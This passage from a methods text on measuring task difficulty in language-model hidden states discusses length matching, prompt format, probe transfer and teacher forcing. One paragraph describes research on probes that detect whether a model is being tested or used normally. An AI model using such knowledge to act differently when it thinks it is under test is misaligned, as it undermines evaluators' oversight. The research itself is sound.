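$$\Delta = \sum_b w_b\,\big(\bar m_{b,\mathrm{hard}} - \bar m_{b,\mathrm{easy}}\big)$$

Here $\bar m_{b,\mathrm{hard}}$ and $\bar m_{b,\mathrm{easy}}$ are the average measures for hard and easy items in bin $b$, and the weights $w_b$ sum to one. When each bin is weighted by its share of the hard items, $\Delta$ estimates how much hard items differ from easy ones of similar length. Bins with only hard or only easy items have to be left out.

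In a wide bin, easy and hard items can still differ in length. Suppose the measure rises by 0.001 per token regardless of difficulty, and one bin covers 100 to 200 tokens. If the easy items in it average 120 tokens and the hard ones 180, their average measures will differ by 0.06 because of length alone. Narrower bins reduce this problem but contain fewer items. The bins for the longest prompts often have the fewest, as they did in Cabrera and colleagues' data.

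The bins must also have the same boundaries for both sets. In *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined whether the distances between a prompt's hidden states resemble distances in a tree. To check for an effect of length, they split each dataset into quarters by prompt length, and the differences between datasets remained in every quarter. But they set the boundaries separately for each dataset, so the shortest quarter of one could still contain longer prompts than the longest quarter of another. The check can show how the measure changes with length within a dataset, but it doesn't compare datasets at equal length.

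Prompt length can also affect the precision of a measure. Yang and colleagues sampled 2,000 groups of four tokens for each prompt and layer. A 20-token prompt has 4,845 possible groups and a 200-token prompt has about 65 million, so the sample covers a much larger share of the shorter prompt's groups. They acknowledge that the variance of their estimates may differ between very short and very long prompts.

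The main drawback of selection, whether by pairs or bins, is that it keeps atypical items. Suppose the easy prompts range from 30 to 120 tokens and the hard ones from 80 to 400. Only prompts of 80 to 120 tokens can be matched, which leaves unusually long easy problems, perhaps arithmetic wrapped in a story, and unusually short hard ones, perhaps number theory questions that fit on two lines. Matching on length has then made the two sets less alike in subject matter. The result is also weak evidence about hard problems of ordinary length. A study should report how many items it discarded and compare the kept and discarded hard items by subject, source and solve rate.

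### Changing the length of existing prompts

Padding the easy prompts lets the researcher keep every item. The padding should usually go before the question, so that the prompt still ends with the same tokens. Padding placed after the question changes which token comes last, although it can't change the hidden states of the question's tokens, because attention covers only earlier tokens.

Padding every prompt to the same length creates a new difference between the easy and hard sets. At a target of 400 tokens, a 60-token easy problem gets 340 tokens of filler, while a 300-token hard problem gets 100. Filler makes up 85% of the easy prompt and 25% of the hard one. The model may process the easy prompt differently because more of its text is irrelevant, which could hide an effect of difficulty or imitate one.

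Running the same easy items with and without padding is more informative. Suppose an internal measure averages 0.30 on easy prompts of 60 tokens, 0.34 on the same prompts padded to 300, and 0.38 on hard prompts of 300. Padding alone reproduces half of the 0.08 gap. The other half may be due to difficulty, or to the fact that most of the text in the hard prompts is relevant and most of the text in the padded ones is not. Repeating the comparison with whitespace, essays and copies of the question shows how much the result depends on the filler. Wilam's design goes further and uses the same three levels of padding for every Python element, so that the effect of padding can't be confused with the effect of the element.

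Padding tokens, which software adds to process prompts of different lengths together, are unsuitable for matching prompt length. If the software masks them correctly, the model ignores them, so they do not reproduce the effects of a longer prompt. Unmasked padding tokens can distort the hidden states. In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) placed up to 128 unmasked padding tokens before 128 instructions and compared the hidden states with the originals. The similarity dropped sharply in Llama-2 and two small Qwen models but changed little in the Gemma models. A researcher can make this error by omitting the attention mask in a popular software library. Short prompts receive the most padding when grouped with long ones, so the mistake would affect easy items more than hard ones.

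Shortening the long prompts avoids the need for filler and works well when the extra text is irrelevant. Du and colleagues asked Mistral-7B to copy out the relevant part of a long prompt and then solve the problem from that copy alone. On GSM8K problems with about 26,000 tokens of added essays, accuracy was 67% with this method and 36% without it. An ordinary hard problem has much less to cut. Removing a condition can change the answer, and tighter wording can make the problem harder or easier to understand. The researcher therefore needs to check that the shortened problem still has the same answer and measure its solve rate again.

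### Building items of fixed length

Researchers who generate their own tasks can vary difficulty while holding length constant. For example, 347 × 286 is harder than 300 × 200 but has the same number of digits. They still need to check that the token counts match, because a tokenizer may split the two differently. They can also generate easy and hard items at several lengths, say 100, 200 and 400 tokens, with the same number of items for each combination of length and difficulty. This makes length and difficulty uncorrelated and lets them test whether difficulty has the same effect at every length.

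Prompts that require a chain of reasoning are harder to match for length. One option is to state five facts in every prompt and ask a question that requires two of them in the easy version and all five in the hard one. The prompts then have the same length, but the easy one contains three irrelevant facts and the hard one none. The researcher could reduce this imbalance by stating ten facts in every prompt, so that the easy version has eight irrelevant facts and the hard version five. The versions would still differ in the number of relevant facts, because that difference is what makes one question harder.

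### When length is part of the difficulty

If hard prompts are longer because they involve more steps, as in the family stories of Curth and colleagues, length is a mediator, and matching on it removes part of the effect of difficulty. In work on sparsity that counts a longer context as a form of difficulty, matching would remove the very difference being studied. When it is unclear why hard prompts are longer, a study should report the gap between easy and hard prompts both with and without matching.

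Many hard problems have both more conditions and more background than easy ones. The researcher can mark the sentences that could be deleted without changing the answer and match the prompts only on the number of tokens in those sentences. The necessary conditions can still differ in length, and their effect stays in the comparison. Two people should mark the sentences independently, without seeing the internal measurements, because even a seemingly unnecessary sentence may make a problem easier to understand.

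## Keeping subject matter and format the same

Two prompts of the same length and difficulty can give different internal measurements if one is a geometry problem and the other a request for a Python function. Studies that take easy items from one dataset and hard items from another usually change the subject or the format along with the difficulty. Format includes the form of the question and answer, the layout of the prompt, and its instructions.

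### How subject and format affect hidden states

Subject matter affects hidden states through vocabulary and notation, so a prompt full of algebraic symbols produces different hidden states from one in plain English. *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge* (2025) found that hidden states cluster by subject in several model families, and that fine-tuning on specific tasks left this separation largely unchanged.

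Format most directly affects the hidden state of the prompt's last token, from which the model predicts the first token of the response. That first token is probably a letter after an instruction to reply with A, B, C or D, but it may be a word like "To" or "Let" after a request to explain the solution. The number of options also sets a minimum for confidence. If all the probability goes to the permitted answers, the top answer has at least 50% on a yes/no question and at least 25% on a question with four options. A model that gives every option equal probability therefore looks twice as confident on the yes/no question.

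A chat template, the fixed text a chat system puts around each message, can make the last token identical in every prompt. The hidden states at that token will still differ because attention brings in information from the question and the instructions.

Small changes in prompt format can affect both a model's accuracy and its hidden states. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only the separators, spacing, capital letters and numbering style of prompts. With LLaMA-2-13B, accuracy on the same task differed by up to 76 percentage points between equivalent formats. With LLaMA-2-7B, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy on one task from 4% to 83%. They also recorded the final hidden state of LLaMA-2-7B for ten formats in each of 31 tasks. A classifier that used the 100 directions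 of greatest variation identified the format with at least 98% accuracy in every task, compared with 10% for guessing.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, compared how much the template and the question affect the next token's logit. They combined 12 templates with 500 questions from each dataset and ran them through 11 models of up to 4 billion parameters. In all but two small GPT-2 models, the template explained more of the logit's variance than the question did. This probably overstates the template's effect on the model's answers, because a template can raise every logit by the same amount without changing any probability. Liu and Chu also measured the distance between the hidden states of prompts with the same meaning. In Llama 3.2 3B, this distance grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. Part of the growth may come from the vectors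 getting longer, since every layer adds to the residual stream.

Datasets differ in many such features, so a probe can easily tell them apart. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, put 250 questions from each of three reasoning datasets into a uniform prompt. At layer 32 of the 40 layers in Qwen3-14B, a linear probe identified the dataset with 100% accuracy. Accuracy was still almost perfect when the only datasets were LogiQA and ARC-Challenge, which both have four answer options. Qwen3-14B answered 94% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly and 73% of the LogiQA questions. A researcher who labelled ARC-Challenge "easy" and LogiQA "hard" would therefore get a nearly perfect difficulty probe, even if the probe had learned only to recognise the dataset.

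Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the separation comes entirely from format, because it disappeared when they removed the information in the hidden states that could be predicted from the dataset, the number of options and the response length. But each dataset represented one type of reasoning, so removing the dataset's influence also removed any effect of reasoning type. This design can't separate the effects of format and reasoning type, so the results don't rule out an effect of reasoning type.

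### HyperLens and its four pairs of datasets

Lu, Fan and Xu (2026), in *HyperLens*, compared easy and hard datasets in four domains and concluded that complex tasks consistently require more "cognitive effort". Their method modifies the logit lens. It takes a hidden state from an intermediate layer, runs it through the model's last $m$ layers, skipping the layers in between, and then converts the result into probabilities. With $m = 0$ it is the ordinary logit lens. The confidence at layer $k$, written $C_k^{(m)}$, is the probability of the top-ranked tokens, averaged over the tokens of the response. Effort is the area above the confidence curve, which Lu and colleagues call the refinement area:

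$$\Omega = \sum_{k \ge i_0} \left(1 - C_k^{(m)}\right)$$

Here $i_0$ is the layer at which confidence starts to rise steadily. If confidence over the last five layers is 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, then Ω is 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0 = 1.6. Ω is larger when confidence rises in later layers, whether or not the model's answer is correct.

For Qwen2.5-7B with $m = 5$, Ω was 1.78 on the easy programming tasks and 3.05 on the hard ones. Across eight models and four domains, Ω was almost always larger on the hard set, and the exceptions were very small. But the sets also differed in ways other than difficulty.

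| Domain | Easy set | Hard set | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH, levels 1–2 | AIME, 2023–2025 | Mix of topics; AIME answers are always whole numbers from 0 to 999; the 2025 contest took place after the release of Qwen2.5, so its problems can't have been in the training data |
| Programming | CoNaLa | APPS | One-line requests against contest problems with a story, constraints and sample data |
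| Logic | RuleTaker | ZebraLogic | True/false statements about given rules against puzzles in which the solver fills in a grid |
| General questions | ARC-Easy | GPQA | School science against graduate-level science, with more technical vocabulary |

The programming examples that Lu and colleagues print show how large these differences can be. The CoNaLa request is ten words long and asks for code that splits a string into words and whitespace. The APPS problem begins with a story of about 170 words in which a contestant can take one of several drinks before a competition, followed by constraints, input and output formats, and a worked sample. Yet the solution only has to add up a list of times after replacing one of them, which isn't obviously harder than splitting the string.

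The choice of $m$ also affects the size of the gap. Lu and colleagues tried $m$ = 1, 3 and 5 for each model and reported the value that gave the largest difference between easy and hard tasks. The largest gap was 2.0 with these values and 1.1 with the ordinary logit lens. Noise alone would produce some of this increase. If the true gap were zero and the three settings gave independent estimates, the largest would average about 0.85 standard errors. With about 100 items per dataset, noise is unlikely to explain a gap of 1.27 in programming. Length and format are a bigger problem, because choosing $m$ to separate two datasets also amplifies the differences they cause. Choosing $m$ on separate items would remove the bias from noise, but not this amplification.

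The general questions are the best check on the claim about difficulty because both the easy and hard sets are multiple choice. Qwen2.5-7B answered 94% of the ARC-Easy questions correctly but only 28% of the GPQA questions, barely better than guessing among four options. In programming, the figures were 87% and 71%. The accuracy gap was about four times as large for the general questions, yet their confidence curves were much closer together. Lu and colleagues suggest that the general questions mainly test reading comprehension and so differ less in difficulty, which is hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. Differences in answer format may instead have inflated the gap between the programming curves, and the general questions don't have those differences. Alternatively, a model may settle on an answer just as quickly when it guesses on a GPQA question as when it can solve the question.

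Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on four further datasets, one per domain, and accuracy fell on almost all the original test sets. Ω usually fell too, and they argue that the models had learned to skip necessary processing. But for Qwen2.5-7B, Ω rose in mathematics and programming, while the total over all response tokens fell sharply. The fine-tuned model wrote formulas and code with little explanation.

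The average Ω per token can rise while the total falls. Suppose a response has 100 connecting words with an Ω of 1 each and 20 formula tokens with an Ω of 4 each, so the average is 1.5 and the total is 180. If fine-tuning removes the connecting words and lowers the Ω of each formula token to 3, the total falls to 60, but the average doubles to 3 even though every remaining token takes less effort than before. Responses to easy and hard problems may also contain different proportions of explanation and formulas, so a higher average Ω on hard tasks need not mean that comparable tokens took more effort.

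The data therefore show that these models tend to become confident later on AIME, APPS and ZebraLogic than on the easier datasets in the same domains, but only suggest that difficulty is the cause. Measuring Ω on all five levels of MATH, with the same prompt and a fixed $m$, would test this more directly. Accuracy and total Ω fell together in the fine-tuning results, but this doesn't show that the lower Ω caused the errors.

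### Graded levels within one dataset

Using one dataset with graded difficulty levels keeps the answer format, the instructions and much of the notation the same. MATH is suitable, but its levels are relative to the subject. Researchers should therefore compare easy and hard problems within each subject and then average the differences, using the same subject weights for every pair of levels.

Topics can still differ within a subject. Easy geometry problems may mostly be about areas of rectangles and hard ones about circles inside triangles, so the word "inscribed" appears far more often at level 5. Comparing only problems on a narrower topic, such as remainders, helps but leaves fewer items. The researcher can also check whether the result holds in each subject separately. If an internal measure rises with difficulty in algebra, geometry and probability, a change of topic is a less likely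 explanation than if it rises only in geometry.

### Templates and altered numbers

A template is a fixed text with slots for names, numbers or facts, as in the family stories of Curth and colleagues. With one, researchers can vary one parameter and keep the rest the same, but a result from one template may depend on its wording. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025) tested seven models with many templates on a trivial task, deciding whether an item belongs to a given set. Few templates led all seven models to answer every query correctly, and many worked perfectly for only one or two models.

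A study should therefore use several templates and base its error estimates on the number of templates as well as the number of items. For $n$ items with $k$ items per template, the effective sample size is roughly

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between measurements from the same template. With $\rho = 0.2$, 500 items from five templates are worth about 24 independent items, while 500 items from fifty templates are worth about 179. If every template has both an easy and a hard version, the researcher can subtract one from the other, which cancels any effect of the template that is the same for both. In that case, $\rho$ describes how strongly the differences within a template resemble each other.

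Bootstrapping over templates is another way to account for shared wording. The researcher repeatedly draws a random sample of templates, with replacement, and recalculates the result using all the items from each sampled template. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) did this because several of its problems shared a template. It used a difficulty probe to predict how robust a model's answers were, and compared the probe with a predictor based only on problem length. On 34 test cases, the probe was 12 percentage points more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2 to 26 points. So the probe probably did better than length alone, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

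Changing only the numbers in a question gives even closer control. For example, a problem about the cost of 12 boxes at £5 each becomes harder with 487 boxes at £36 each, while the story and the operation stay the same. The researcher can then subtract the easy measurement from the hard one for each story. Both versions should have new numbers, because the original question may have been in the model's training data. The researcher should check the answers as well as the token counts, since new numbers can give an impossible result such as half a person.

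This method varies only the difficulty of the arithmetic. An internal measure that rises with larger numbers may not rise for problems that need a longer proof or an unfamiliar idea. The method is also of little use for factual questions, because changing a date or a name produces a different question.

### Choosing a shared answer format

When easy and hard items come from different sources, researchers can rewrite them all in one answer format. This removes format as a confounder, but it can change which items are hard. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* compared three answer formats for planning tasks, in which a model reasons about sequences of actions and their effects. The table shows average accuracy on six of the tasks.

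| Task | Free-form | Multiple choice | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the effects of an action | 46.0% | 83.4% | 85.3% |
| Find the first invalid step in a plan | 45.5% | 49.2% | 71.3% |
| Decide which facts can ever become true | 29.1% | 72.1% | 75.2% |
| Name a fact that must hold in every valid plan | 24.5% | 76.9% | 76.8% |
| List the actions possible now | 15.5% | 78.8% | 81.7% |
| Find an action that can never become possible | 2.9% | 65.6% | 62.5% |

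Guessing explains some of the improvement, but not why the tasks' order of difficulty changes. Listing the possible actions is the second-hardest task in free form and the second-easiest in multiple choice, while finding the first invalid step moves from second-easiest to hardest. A free-form list must contain every possible action, whereas a multiple-choice answer only requires recognising the correct option. For the invalid step, the free-form answer is just a step number, so options help less. Difficulty labels from one format may therefore be wrong in another, and researchers should measure the solve rate again after changing the format.

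A strict format can also cause errors that have nothing to do with the question. In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) tested models on questions from seven datasets in five answer formats, including plain answers, labelled fields and JSON. The accuracy gap between the best and worst formats averaged 76 percentage points for Phi-4 and 2 for Qwen-2.5-72B. Most of the loss came from answers that the scoring program couldn't read. When Phi-4 had to answer in JSON, it began 85% of its responses with code-formatting marks, and its accuracy was 0.7%. Prompt length doesn't explain the average gap, which was almost the same when Mehta kept only groups of prompts within 5% of each other in token count. The gaps may be larger than under normal settings, because Mehta limited every response to 24 tokens, which left little room for the format that required reasoning before the answer.

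If a study uses solve rates as difficulty labels, such formatting errors can make an easy question look hard, so researchers should report unreadable answers separately from wrong ones. They should also check the format of any information in the prompt. In a small pilot test, the planning study gave Qwen3.5-27B the same supporting information as either JSON or a bulleted list. Accuracy was 43% with JSON and 52% with bullets.

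A researcher can present both easy and hard items in two formats rather than one, and compare easy with hard within each format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) used a similar design to test probes that supposedly detect whether a model is in a test or in ordinary use. Researchers usually train such probes on benchmark questions and chat messages, which also differ in format. Devbunova matched the two sets by length and trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B. When ordinary chat messages appeared in a benchmark format, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. After training on examples of both contexts in both formats, it made this mistake 7.2% of the time.

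Even this design left some differences between sources. All the informal test examples came from one collection of dialogues, so the second probe may partly have learned to recognise that collection. Devbunova also rewrote only messages that suited a benchmark format, since many can't sensibly become multiple-choice or structured word problems. A difficulty study would have the same selection problem. A hard proof may have no multiple-choice version that keeps its difficulty, and dropping such items leaves an unrepresentative hard set. If the gap between easy and hard items is 0.06 in free form and 0.01 in multiple choice, averaging the two would hide that the effect depends on the format.

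### Testing on held-out tasks

Leave-one-task-out testing can show whether a difficulty probe relies on the subject or format. Researchers train the probe on all tasks but one, test it on the remaining task, and repeat for every task. A random split is a weaker test because it puts items from the same task in both the training and test sets, so the probe could identify the task and predict its average difficulty.

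The planning study applied this method to eight tasks with 130 items each. It gave every item two IRT difficulty values, one for reasoning about single actions and their effects and one for exploring all the situations that could arise. Linear probes then predicted both values from the hidden states of Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B. The study compared the probes with predictors that used only the identity of the task or four simple properties of the planning problem, such as the number of actions and the length of the plan. The table gives the mean squared error on held-out tasks, where lower is better.

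| Predictor | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 3.29 | 2.72 |
| Task identity | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Simple properties of the problem | 3.81 | 3.81 |
| Hidden states without the part predictable from those properties | 3.37 | 3.60 |
| Hidden states with shuffled difficulty values | 3.99 | 4.24 |

The hidden states gave the best predictions in both models. Compared with the simple properties, they reduced the error by 14% in the 9B model and 29% in the 27B model. Some information about difficulty therefore carried over to unfamiliar planning tasks.

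The task-identity baseline is weaker than it looks. It represents each task as a separate yes/no variable, and the variable for the held-out task is always "no" during training. The predictor therefore learns nothing about that task and makes the same prediction for every item in it. Beating this baseline shows only that the probe does better than a constant guess. The baseline that uses simple properties, such as plan length, is harder to beat because it can apply what it learned about them to a new task.

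The study also reports that the signal is stronger in the larger model, but most of the difference may come from simple properties. Removing the part of the hidden states that these properties predict raised the error from 2.72 to 3.60 in the 27B model but only from 3.29 to 3.37 in the 9B model, so the remaining signal was weaker in the larger model.

Two features of the design make the results less certain. First, the study tried every layer and reported the one with the lowest error on the held-out tasks (layer 13 in the 9B model and layer 52 in the 27B model). This favours the hidden states, since the baselines had no layers to choose from. Selecting the layer using only the training tasks would avoid the problem. Second, there are only eight tasks, and their average difficulty varies greatly, from −3.17 to 3.63 on the second scale. The error therefore depends heavily on how well the probe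 predicts eight averages, even though the study has 1,040 items.

How much a new task differs from the training task also matters. All eight planning tasks use the same 13 planning domains and similar notation, so a probe could still rely on features they share. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) found that a probe trained on GSM8K to predict correct answers worked well on OlympiadBench, but both datasets consist of mathematics problems. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) tested probes of model uncertainty across a wider range of tasks. Performance dropped on new datasets of the same task type and dropped further when the task type changed, such as from open questions to multiple choice. Probes on raw hidden states also lost much of the advantage they had on familiar data.

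*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to distinguish between recovering and failed reasoning, one on each of 25 tasks, and tested each probe on the other 24. In both models, performance was above chance in 587 of the 600 combinations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUC was 0.71 between tasks with the same type of reasoning and 0.65 between tasks with different types. Transfer from arithmetic to other types was weaker, at 0.55 to 0.60. These probes therefore used some information common to many tasks and some specific to a type of reasoning.

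A difficulty probe trained on arithmetic may fail on law even if it measures arithmetic difficulty correctly, because the model may represent difficulty differently in the two subjects. To distinguish this from reliance on format, the researcher can first test the probe on a held-out template or answer format within the same subject, and then on a held-out subject. If the probe fails the first test, that suggests it relies on wording or format. If it passes the first but fails the second, that suggests it measures something specific to the subject, which may still be difficulty.

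## Supplying the correct answer in advance

Even when easy and hard prompts match in length, subject and format, the model's responses to hard tasks tend to be longer and more often wrong. An internal measure taken over the response therefore compares hidden states from different content. This problem affects the confidence measure of Lu and colleagues. One of their models, Llama3-8B, solved 52% of the easy mathematics problems and 4% of the AIME problems, so its average for the hard set comes almost entirely from wrong answers, while its average for the easy set comes from a roughly even mix of right and wrong ones.

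A researcher can remove this difference by placing the correct answer in the model's input and recording the hidden states as the model processes it. This is called teacher forcing, and the supplied text is called a prefilled answer. Every answer is then correct, and the researcher can also choose answers of equal length. But the model may still be unable to solve the problem on its own, and the supplied text can itself affect the measurement.

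### Keeping only correct responses

A simpler remedy is to let the model respond freely and discard the wrong responses, but this leaves few hard items. The AIME contests of 2023 to 2025 have 90 problems, so if a model solves 4% of them, about four remain.

A larger set of problems would not fix the other drawback, which is that the remaining hard items are the easiest ones. If items have solve rates $p$ with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the model attempts each item once, the average solve rate of the items it gets right is

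$$\mathbb{E}[p \mid \text{correct}] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]} = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

Suppose half the hard items have a solve rate of 10% and half have 50%. Their mean solve rate is 30%, but it rises to 43% if we keep only the correctly answered items, because five out of six of those come from the 50% group. If the easy items are split the same way between solve rates of 90% and 98%, their mean rises only from 94.0% to 94.2%. Filtering for correct answers therefore makes the hard set considerably easier but hardly changes the easy set.

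Keeping only correct answers can also change a study's conclusion. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens to find the earliest layer at which each token of a factual answer is the top prediction. They kept only correct answers in their main analysis because it is hard to tell where a wrong answer ends. In Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, single-token answers appeared at about layer 15 and the first token of longer answers at about layer 25. When they repeated the analysis on wrong answers, using Gemini 2.5 to mark where each one ended, longer answers did not need more layers on average.

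### One forward pass with the reference answer

Teacher forcing has four steps:

1. Join the prompt and the reference answer into one sequence of tokens. For a chat model, the answer goes after the marker that opens the model's turn.
2. Run the model once over the whole sequence, without generating anything.
3. Take the hidden states at the positions from which the model predicts each answer token.
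4. Compute the internal measure from those hidden states.

Developers train models in much the same way. As *Controllable AI* (2026) explains, the correct text is available at every position from the start, so the model can process all positions at once. However, the model never has to continue from its own errors during this training, a problem known as exposure bias.

The third step is easy to get wrong because each hidden state predicts the next token, not the token at its own position. If the prompt has $n$ tokens, the state at position $n + t - 1$ predicts answer token $t$. Suppose the prompt is "47×36=", the answer is 1692, and the tokenizer treats every digit and symbol as one token. The prompt then occupies positions 1 to 6.

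| Position | Token at this position | Token predicted from this position |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | = | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 6 |
| 8 | 6 | 9 |
| 9 | 9 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | Whatever follows the answer |

The researcher should read the states at positions 6 to 9, which predict the answer tokens at positions 7 to 10. Reading positions 7 to 10 instead would leave out position 6, the only one of these states computed before any of the answer was visible, and include position 10, which has no answer token left to predict. If the answer is a single token, this mistake means the researcher reads only the wrong state.

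An easy counterpart is "40×30=" with the answer 1200. Both prompts have six tokens, and both answers are correct and have four tokens. The items still differ in their digits, in the probability the model assigns to the answer, and in how easily the later digits can be predicted from the earlier ones, since the final zeros of 1200 are easier to predict than the 9 and 2 of 1692.

Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the hidden state at position 6, the last prompt token, is the same whether the researcher supplies the correct answer (1692), a wrong answer or nothing. The reference answer only determines which token to look up with the logit lens at that position. A measure such as sparsity needs no target token, so teacher forcing doesn't change its value there and can't correct for the fact that the model is about to give a wrong answer.

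If the model would have written 1692 by itself, its hidden states at all four positions are the same as in free generation, apart from rounding. Teacher forcing changes the measurement only when the supplied text differs from what the model would have written.

### Later tokens are easier to predict

When the model predicts the second and later answer tokens, it has already seen part of the correct answer. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, Gupta and colleagues found that the first token appeared at about layer 27, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12. Reporting only the average, about layer 20, would hide that the first token took more than twice as many layers as the third.

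The problem is worse for full written solutions, which contain many words that are easy to predict. On text from Wikipedia, determiners such as "the" first became the top-ranked prediction at about layer 5, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. Suppose one solution has 70% easy words and 30% content words, while another has equal shares. Their average layers would be 9.5 and 12.5, even if the two problems were equally hard. This affects studies of layer use that average over answer tokens, such as the one by Csordás and colleagues.

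A common word can get an early layer number simply because it is the default guess, before the model has finished computing its prediction. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most common in the language. Gupta and colleagues interpret these as guesses from overall word frequency, and about 80% of them changed by the final layer. But the word types came in a similar order when they instead recorded the layer after which a token stayed on top.

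Using only the first answer token avoids both problems, provided that token carries information. Openings such as "The answer is" should go in the prompt so that the first supplied token is part of the answer. Even then, the first token may test only part of the task. For example, predicting the 1 in 1692 requires only a rough estimate of the product. Researchers who need the whole answer should report each position separately and compare answers with the same number of tokens.

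The number of tokens in a word can matter too. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) split ordinary words into more tokens and tested at which layer the last token's hidden state carried the information from the first token. By its main criterion, this happened by layer 2 for two-token words and by layer 6 for six-token words. Hard problems with rarer technical terms could therefore show later processing because the tokenizer splits those terms into more tokens.

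### Evidence from model editing

Research on model editing provides some of the clearest evidence of how teacher forcing affects results. Model editing changes a fact stored in a model, such as where a person works, by altering a small part of the model's weights. Researchers commonly use teacher forcing to test the edited model on both the new fact and unrelated facts that should stay the same.

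Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, examined how model editing is tested on unrelated facts. They gave an unedited Llama-3-8B 2,000 questions from ZsRE, a dataset of factual questions. Another language model judged that 33% of Llama's free responses agreed with the dataset's answers. They then measured teacher-forced accuracy, the share of answer tokens that the model ranked first when given the question and the correct earlier tokens. It was 40.6% on the questions where Llama's free response had agreed with the dataset and 37.6% on the others, so the measure barely distinguished facts the model could state from facts it could not.

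Two effects probably narrow this gap. First, once "Massachusetts" is in the input, "Institute of Technology" is a likely continuation whatever the question was, which raises the score on unknown facts. Second, the score on known facts is low because the model would often phrase the answer differently. Even when its response agreed with the dataset, it matched the reference answer exactly in only 0.5% of cases.

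Liu and colleagues also edited 2,000 facts while varying how strongly the method protected other knowledge. Teacher-forced accuracy on unrelated questions stayed between 38.5% and 43.4%. But under the weakest protection, the top-ranked next token at the last token of the question changed for 71% of questions. An average over supplied tokens can therefore stay almost constant even when the model's top choice for the first token of its answer often changes. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing next-token distributions at the last token of the question, though they acknowledge that this misses later parts of the response.

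Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared teacher forcing directly with free generation. They edited Llama-3-8B using five methods and tested it on 3,000 questions. The table shows the share of answer tokens that were correct when the prompt included task instructions. Both columns use the same scoring and answer length.

| Editing method | Correct answer supplied | Free generation |
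|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 93.7% | 80.0% |
| ROME | 93.0% | 85.1% |
| MEMIT | 90.7% | 78.6% |
| WISE | 83.8% | 59.2% |
| GRACE | 41.2% | 3.6% |

Teacher forcing replaces each wrong token before the next prediction, so it can't lead to more wrong tokens as it can in free generation. The two weakest methods gained most from teacher forcing. Without task instructions, the gap was smaller, ranging from zero for FT-M to 14 percentage points for WISE. Yang and colleagues also report a much larger overall drop, from about 96% in the usual tests to 38.5% in realistic ones, but much of it comes from other changes, such as letting the model decide when to stop.

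If hard tasks behave like the weaker editing methods, teacher forcing will make easy and hard tasks look more alike than they are in free generation. This is only an analogy, because both studies compared edited models and measured their outputs rather than their hidden states.

### Answers the model finds unlikely

The model often assigns a low probability to the correct answer to a hard question. The tokens in that answer therefore have high surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each token. A difference in hidden states between easy and hard items may then be caused by this higher surprisal.

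G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models process their own text differently from text by others. They gave five chat models the responses that each of the five had written to the same 20 questions, and measured the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is low when the model is confident. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own responses. The difference was 0.1 to 0.4 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms) in models of about 70 billion parameters and close to zero in models of about 2 billion. Llama-3.1-70B showed almost no difference before its training as a chat model.

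They then tested the role of surprisal by adding a single token to a fixed text. Some of these tokens were likely and others unlikely. The relative change in entropy followed an approximately linear rule:

$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

Here $H$ and $H'$ are the entropy before and after the added token, $S$ is its surprisal, and $a$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. If $H$ is 1 nat, a token with a probability of 37% is about as surprising as expected, while one with a probability of 5% has a surprisal of about 3 nats and raises the predicted entropy. Shifting the hidden states along the direction associated with surprisal also raised entropy, which suggests a causal link.

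The hidden states also differ. G. and Lindsey gave Llama-3.1-70B conversations in the same chat format, with assistant replies written either by Llama itself or by a much smaller Qwen model. For each kind of reply, they found the directions along which the hidden states varied with entropy and surprisal. The two sets of directions were almost at right angles. A probe trained on a model's own responses may therefore fail on supplied answers, even if both contain the same information. But the smaller model's replies probably also differed in quality, so authorship may not explain the whole difference.

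A short prefilled phrase can have a lasting effect. In one experiment, the model was asked to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but its response was prefilled with "Haggis is". Entropy over the next few hundred tokens was higher than when the question had asked about haggis, and this held for all eight topics tested. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.1 called an out-of-place prefilled word, "bread", an accident, but accepted it when the researchers had inserted a representation of "bread" into its earlier activations. A model's reaction to prefilled text can thus depend on whether the text fits its internal state before the response.

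### Checking for a reaction to the text

A study should report the log-probability of every supplied answer:

$$\log P(y \mid q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

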